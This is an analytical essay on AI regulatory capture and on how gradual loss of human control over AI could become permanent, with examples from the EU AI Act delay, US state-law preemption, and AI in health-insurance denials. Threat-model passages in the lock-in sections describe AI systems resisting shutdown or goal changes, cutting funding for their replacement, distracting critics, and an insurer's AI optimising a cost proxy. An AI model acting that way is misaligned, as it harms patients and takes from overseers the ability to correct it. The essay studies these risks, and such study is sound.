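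So businesses were not overwhelming officials with studies, at least through this channel. They sent 709 of the 2,664 comments studied, more than any other group, though the study left out thousands of shorter comments, mostly from individuals. A long comment with few citations can still take days to answer. Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals had not led to a regulation. They cite mixed evidence from other fields. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

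Journalists have come closer to linking a lobbying request to a change in the rules. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk, and that several changes the company proposed later appeared in the draft AI Act. But legislators may have had their own reasons for those changes, and the same draft added duties for developers like OpenAI.

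### Europe's postponed rules

In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a law that delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The law also delayed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028 (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). These rules require people to oversee AI systems in use, so they bear more directly on a gradual loss of control than most of the rules for developers do.

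In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day, but in November the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months. Companies also had good access to the people making the decision. Wei and colleagues report that 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

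The Commission had practical reasons for a delay, even though granting one on request looks like capture. The Act requires companies to manage risks, and technical standards set out how. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. International standards often take about three years, so the timetable was ambitious. Without the standards, a company selling recruitment software would have had to guess how to test it for bias, and might have had to redo the work later.

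Industry may share the blame for the missing standards, since company employees do much of the drafting. In early 2024, one of the 17 experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues suggested that some companies could be delaying the work on purpose, but this was only a suspicion. AI companies are even less likely to have delayed the national authorities, which governments had been slow to name and fund. In a country with no working authority, the rules would have protected few people in August 2026 anyway. But postponing the rules removed a deadline that might have made governments hurry.

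European leaders also feared that regulation would leave their economies further behind America and China. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness was influential, called for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI. The following month the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, explicitly advocated deregulation, as Birhane and colleagues note. Companies encourage this fear, but European politicians can see for themselves that the leading AI developers are elsewhere, and a delay they chose out of their own fear would not be capture.

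People also disagree about whether the delay harmed the public. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and complains that the EU postponed them without fixing them. Someone who expected the rules to prevent thousands of unfair rejections would think the 16-month delay caused avoidable harm.

Even without lobbying, the standards and the authorities would have been late, so the Commission would probably have postponed something. Lobbying is more likely to have affected the length and form of the delay. The Commission proposed starting the rules for stand-alone systems six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, so companies will get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. A wish to give companies certainty might explain that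 choice, but unfinished standards do not.

The outcome is also evidence against the idea that the richest developers got what they wanted. The companies' letter had asked to pause the duties for general-purpose models too, but those duties began on schedule in August 2025. Industry pressure probably contributed to the delay in the high-risk rules, but capture remains unproven because nobody has shown how much of the delay that pressure caused. Internal drafts could provide evidence, for example if they showed that officials lengthened the delay after a company asked them to.

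### Overriding state laws

The charge of capture better fits the US effort to override state AI laws, which can't be explained by an unfinished standard. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws it considered burdensome. The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, after Congress had also left an override out of its annual defence bill, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

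Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state AI rules. This overstates it, because a president cannot repeal a state's law. New York's governor signed the state's law on advanced models days after the order, although in a weaker form than the legislature had passed.

The administration argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Another argument for a national law is democratic. A developer that sells the same model everywhere may have to follow the strictest state's rules, which lets Californian voters decide what Texans can buy. But this is a reason to replace state laws with a national one, and removing them first would leave a period with neither. If companies objected only to the inconsistency, they should be willing to accept a strict national law in exchange for the removal of state laws.

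Here the policy closely matches what much of the industry asked for, and the super PACs' spending shows an intent to influence policy, but it is harder to establish that the industry's influence caused the outcome. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, championed the order. The industry may have won the president over, or he may have appointed people like Sacks because he already agreed with them. Either way, the industry's influence had clear limits, since almost every senator had voted against what it wanted.

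### The charge that companies want strict rules

Sacks himself accuses an AI company of seeking capture, but through rules that are too strict. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

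This charge is based on Stigler's theory that established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. Dickinson cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, who argued in 2025 that rapid innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to capture. Large companies could use these advantages to get strict rules as well as weak ones. If compulsory testing cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on testing, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

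Amodei had answered a similar accusation from Sacks in October 2025, pointing out that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California's law for companies with revenue below $500 million. That exemption protects start-ups, but not a mid-sized challenger with $600 million in revenue, which would still pay more than 3 per cent in the example. The proposed waiting period is harder to explain as an attack on competitors, because it would hurt the leading developers most, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up. The leaders could still gain if a legal pause let them all avoid an expensive race.

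Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One said that developers were not yet trying to protect themselves this way because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer applies, because OpenAI and Anthropic now have far more to protect. Campaign Legal Center reports that each is worth close to $1 trillion.

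A few weeks before Sacks attacked Amodei's plan as capture, safety advocates criticised Anthropic for seeking rules that were too weak. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this last part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

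Both accusations could be true of the same bill. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then avoid new costs while their competitors had to spend more to catch up. One way to test for this is to compare each duty in a proposal with the company's existing practice. Anthropic already assesses its models' risks, so requiring this would cost it little. Government power to block its training runs could cost it a great deal, which makes that part of Amodei's plan harder to dismiss as self-interest.

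Companies that warn about capture also have interests at stake. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these warnings, including those from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and later helped to fund Leading the Future. A self-interested warning can still be correct, but capture through strict rules cannot explain why AI rules are weak today, since the United States has no federal licence for AI developers that could keep anyone out. The risk of such capture is a reason for legislators to take care when writing stricter rules.

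Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, schools, media companies and the healthcare industry among the groups whose income AI threatens. Doctors might lobby for a rule that one of them must check every treatment an AI system recommends. The rule would protect their jobs and keep hospitals able to work without the system. It would not be capture if patients were better off overall. Professions like medicine could therefore become a strong lobby against handing decisions to AI, as long as hospitals need enough doctors for a strike to matter.

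## When delayed correction becomes permanent loss of control

Understaffed agencies, late laws and lobbying can delay correction for decades, but a society can still recover, as the United States did from leaded petrol. A gradual loss of control becomes permanent only if something stops people from acting once they want to.

### Five mechanisms of lock-in

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes five mechanisms that could turn Christiano's scenario into lock-in.

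1. Short-term incentives. A police chief who gives up a cheap but biased crime-prediction system may see reported crime rise and miss a promotion, so each department keeps its system.
2. Regulatory capture. Executives who profit from AI systems that pursue proxies lobby against limits on them.
3. Genuine ambiguity. The official figures keep improving, because the systems pursue exactly those figures, while critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong.
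4. Dependency. Society cannot function without the systems and has stopped training people who could replace them, for example by closing most medical schools.
5. Opposition by the AI systems. The systems resist attempts to switch them off or change their goals, because either would lower their scores.

Clarke expects the first three to delay correction, and dependency and opposition to make the loss permanent. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah agreed that these two were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and considered the other three less important but still relevant. If they are right, then even if AI companies had captured every regulator, that would not show that people had permanently lost control.

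Clarke compares dependence on AI to dependence on electricity. If researchers found that using electricity would make the distant future worse, people would modify the grid and dispute the research rather than give up electricity. But this dependence is not in itself a loss of control, because governments still decide how companies generate electricity and what they may charge. Dependence on AI would be more dangerous if people also relied on AI systems to decide how to use and regulate AI.

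Opposition could be minor or severe. A police system that has to minimise complaints by the end of each day might give better protection to people who do not complain. A more general system with long-term goals could cut funding for research into its replacement, or distract the people campaigning against it. This second kind is close to the older picture of AI catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power, so an account that depends on it can no longer claim that people would lose control without any system doing so.

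Shah also thought people would have to act early. As long as AI systems replace only individual workers, an institution may remain about as easy to inspect as it is now. By the time AI systems replace whole institutions, Shah expected it to be too late to do much.

### The New Zealand example

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. They later sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because those without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade also made the Māori richer at first, so it was hard to tell whether the British presence was bad for them. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers.

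In 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once they had established themselves, they broke agreements about land, confiscated more of it and fought the Māori who resisted. By 1872 they had a large say in the country's future, and the Māori have never regained the control they had a century earlier.

Short-term incentives and ambiguity explain why the tribes kept selling land, but many Māori saw the danger and organised against it. In 1858 several tribes chose a king, partly to stop the sales, and in 1863 British troops invaded his territory. This attempt at correction failed because the British used an army against it. New Zealand is therefore good evidence that opposition can make a loss permanent, but it offers little evidence about AI systems that do not oppose anyone.

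Clarke's example of the move from hunting to farming illustrates dependency better. Farming communities grew too large to live by hunting and probably lost the skills for it, even though farming arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive and suggests that others look for cases where the same mechanisms did not lead to lock-in. Without those cases, we cannot tell how often dependency becomes permanent.

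### A deadline for correction

In a simple model of delay and lock-in, people lose control if they take longer to detect a harm, decide what to do and enforce the decision than the harm takes to become impractical to reverse. Detecting a harm includes tracing its cause, and deciding what to do includes getting the legal power to act.

Collingridge warned that harm from a technology becomes more costly to reverse as people reorganise around it. The numbers in this example and the table are invented. Suppose that reversing a harm would cost $10 billion at the start, and that this cost grows by 20 per cent a year. If the country can afford at most $100 billion, it has about 12.6 years to act. Regulators who need four years to detect the harm, three to decide and two to enforce will finish in nine years, with about 3.6 years to spare. The table adds four years for each serious failure.

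| Case | Detect | Decide | Enforce | Total years | Years until unaffordable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators work normally | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 12.6 | Corrected |
| Firms know much more than the regulator | 8 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 12.6 | Too late |
| Industry influence delays the decision | 4 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 12.6 | Too late |
| The legislature is slow to update the law | 4 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 12.6 | Too late |
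| The regulator has too few staff | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 12.6 | Too late |
| Milder shortages of information and staff | 6 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 12.6 | Too late |
| Regulators work normally, but the cost grows by 30% a year | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8.8 | Too late |
| All four serious failures, but the cost does not grow | 8 | 11 | 6 | 25 | No limit | Corrected late |

Any one of the four failures can delay correction until it is no longer possible, so disproving one does not refute the argument that loss of control could become permanent. Even if AI companies had no influence on politicians, for example, a shortage of inspectors could still cause the delay. Control may also be lost permanently without any regulatory failure, if dependency on AI grows so fast that regulators working as well as they usually do are still too late.

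In this model, loss of control becomes permanent only if there is lock-in, meaning that the cost of reversal grows over time. If all four failures occur but that cost doesn't grow, correction takes 25 years. Many people may suffer or die in that time, but the country can still end the harm for $10 billion.

In the model, halving the time for every regulatory step would save four and a half years. Halving the growth in the cost of reversal, from 20 to 10 per cent a year, would move the deadline from 12.6 years to about 24. This suggests that governments should first slow the growth in that cost. A hospital that keeps enough doctors in practice, for example, may do more to prevent a permanent loss of control than a faster regulator would.

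In practice, agencies can enforce some rules while they are still investigating, and people may pay more to reverse a harm as it gets worse. The most important unknown is how quickly reliance on AI becomes more expensive to reverse, which nobody has measured. Until someone does, we cannot say whether a ten-year delay would make a loss of control permanent or only more expensive to reverse.

### Delays that grow

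The table treats each delay as fixed, but Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback loops that could lengthen it. In one, companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and spend some of the money influencing policy and public opinion. The new policies let them replace more workers, which gives them more money to spend.

Another feedback loop involves the state. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, run the administration and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. It could also replace soldiers and police officers with machines that cannot refuse an order to fire on protesters, as humans can.

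One attempted remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, could make this worse. People would rely on the state for their living just as the state stopped needing them, and they would be safe from poverty only as long as the government chose to keep paying.

Suppose that correcting a harm would take nine years of work, but each passing year adds obstacles that take another six months to overcome. Correction then takes 18 years, which is past the 12.6-year deadline. If each year adds a full year of obstacles, reformers never finish, even if they could always afford the reversal. Delay that creates enough new obstacles can therefore make a loss permanent without any fixed deadline.

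The loops could be weak. Companies that visibly profit from replacing workers may provoke voters into restraining them while votes still matter. Income from a natural resource doesn't always weaken democracy either. Norway found oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so we can't infer from its case what would happen in a state that didn't need its citizens' taxes or work.

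### AI and health insurance

American health insurance is a useful real example because insurers already use AI and regulators collect figures on their decisions. Many insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve certain treatments before they will pay. Refusing a treatment saves money immediately, and the insurer can measure the saving exactly, but harm to the patient may appear years later or never reach the insurer's records. An AI system rewarded for cutting measured costs would optimise a proxy for good care at a fair price.

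The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversee Medicare Advantage, the private plans that covered 33 million older and disabled Americans in 2024. State insurance commissioners oversee many other plans. The Labor Department oversees plans in which employers pay their workers' claims themselves. These plans are mostly exempt from state laws.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those. That makes about 380,000 successful appeals, compared with 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged.

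The high success rate suggests that many patients who never appealed would have won. It does not prove that most denials were wrong, because people may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, and some of the original requests lacked paperwork. The appeals system can expose wrongful denials only when patients appeal, though the share of denials appealed has risen from 7.5 per cent in 2019.

These figures do not show which denials involved AI. KFF Health News cites reports by ProPublica and others that insurers used algorithms to deny claims rapidly, apparently with little review by a doctor. When a House committee questioned insurers, Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, said AI is "never used for a denial". Outsiders cannot check such statements against the federal figures.

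Regulators and legislators have already made several corrections. A federal rule that took effect in 2023 stops Medicare Advantage insurers from applying stricter criteria than the government's own Medicare programme uses. According to California Insider, another rule requires insurers to give specific reasons for denials from 2026 and to publish how many requests they deny and how many denials they overturn.

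States have acted too. Lattof (2026) found in *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* that bills on AI and health rose from 15 in 2023 to 168 in 2025. Most of them failed, but by April 2026 nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. Georgia passed one in May. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that this year's laws share the principle that insurers may use AI to help with decisions but not as the sole basis for denying care.

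Some states are also closing the information gap. Maryland insurers must tell the state's commissioner every quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. Washington requires annual reports on AI-assisted denials, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*.

The corrections have weak points. A doctor can satisfy a law on human review by approving whatever the system recommends. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) also notes that the Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws, which could remove some of the new protections. Still, legislators noticed a problem and began to act on it within a few years, contrary to what a strong version of the gradual account would predict.

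### How the correction could fail for good

Suppose that by 2035 an AI system decides all of an insurer's coverage requests and appeals, and the insurer rewards it for lowering spending per patient. A doctor signs 400 denials a day because the law requires a human decision. The share of appeals that succeed falls from 80 to 20 per cent. CMS could conclude that the first decisions have improved, when the system has actually become better at defending bad ones. No insurer has been shown to have gone this far.

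Patients would suffer, but the country could probably still reverse the change. If a proper review took half an hour, reviewing all 4.1 million denials from 2024 would take about two million hours, or the full-time work of roughly 1,100 doctors. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $340 million a year, or around $10 for each person in a Medicare Advantage plan. The country could afford even several times that amount.

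Correction would fail permanently only if much more went wrong outside the insurer. Hospitals would have to rely on AI advice for so long that few doctors could judge for themselves whether a treatment was necessary. Researchers would have to stop running independent trials, leaving past AI decisions as the only guide to good care. And regulators would have to check insurers with AI systems that made the same mistakes as the insurers' systems. CMS has been testing AI for prior authorisation in its own Medicare programme since January 2026, but only in six states and for a short list of services.

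For the loss of control to be permanent, patients would also need to have lost their political influence. Otherwise, they could vote for a government that trained more doctors and restarted the trials. The insurer's AI system could contribute to a gradual loss of control, but only changes across medicine and politics as a whole could make that loss permanent.

### What an account must state

As the insurance example shows, "regulators will fail" is too vague a prediction. Anyone who makes it should name the harm, the regulator and the step that fails, so that others know where to look for evidence. They should also identify the cause of the failure, which determines the remedy, and the length of the delay and the source of lock-in, which determine whether the failure is permanent. Courts or voters could still correct the harm unless something stops them too. Finally, they should say what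 observation would prove the prediction wrong.

| What to state | A hypothetical account for health insurance |
|---|---|
| The harm | Patients miss care they need because AI systems pursue lower spending |
| The regulator | CMS, for Medicare Advantage |
| The step that fails | Detection |
| The cause | Information asymmetry, because the same AI system decides requests and appeals |
| The length of the delay | 15 to 20 years |
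| The source of lock-in | After 12 years, too few doctors can judge treatments without AI, and nobody can train more |
| Why courts and voters do not compensate | Patients cannot prove that a denial was wrong, and voters like the lower premiums |
| What would refute it | Within 12 years, CMS finds the errors by having independent doctors review a random sample, and makes insurers fix them |

This account may well be false, but people could check it. They could also intervene at particular points, for example by paying for the independent reviews now.

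The best-known accounts supply only part of the list. Christiano explains the cause of the harm but does not name a regulator or estimate how long correction would take. Kulveit and colleagues explain why voters might lose their influence but do not compare how long that would take with how long regulators need. They suggest quantities to track, including AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Adding thresholds could turn these into tests. For example, an account might predict that voters would lose control of tax policy once AI systems produced half of national income. It would be wrong if voters could still raise taxes on AI companies at that point.

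It would be unfair to demand exact dates from people who warn of a permanent loss of control. A range such as "10 to 30 years" is enough if they also explain why reversal would become impossible within that time. William Mansfield Clark's 1922 warning about leaded petrol was right, even though he could not have said how long it would take to remove the lead.

### Voters push back

In the November 2026 midterm elections, American voters showed that they could still resist the AI industry. They sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also opposed data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

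Money from the industry did not prevent this. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, and that their side lost the competitive general election on which they spent the most. The winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races had backed losing candidates. But consistent with Stigler's theory, the crypto groups, which outspent the AI groups, did better in primaries, where fewer people vote.

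How much AI itself mattered in the elections is uncertain. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. In the webinar Mills describes, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Both can be true, since someone can care about data centres and still vote mainly on the cost of living.

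Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 strong supporters of AI among the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost their seats, but this count is easy to misread. If 80 per cent of all House Republicans had similar records, a random group of 15 would include about 12 strong supporters. Republicans also lost for many reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

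Voters were mostly reacting to harms they could see or measure, such as large buildings and higher electricity bills, much as people in China complained about dust. A town that blocks a data centre does not change how many decisions its hospital leaves to AI, because the hospital can use a data centre in another state. Some voters had a broader worry. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said people felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", but he admitted that policymakers did not yet have robust answers to workers' fears about AI.

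The elections could still lead to policies that cover more than data centres. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping that a weakened President Trump will be more willing to agree. If Congress passes no significant AI law in the next few years despite this support, that would be better evidence of a blocked decision than the stalled bills of 2026.

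### Brakes on AI development

The US government has also shown that it can act quickly without a new AI law. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. In both cases, the government intervened while few customers depended on the models.

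Companies have sometimes slowed down on their own. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models after the Hugging Face breach. Clarke hoped institutions would prepare for warnings like this breach, but also feared that slow change might produce none, or only ones that people ignore.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could move too fast for people to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

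The letter is evidence that some of the people closest to the technology have noticed a danger and want governments to be able to act. The signatories also say that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. This is Clarke's first mechanism operating among people who already recognise the problem.

If governments develop these tools, they could gain time before AI systems become able to replace whole institutions or oppose correction. But dependence on AI could keep growing during a pause, as hospitals and insurers hand over more decisions to the models they already have.
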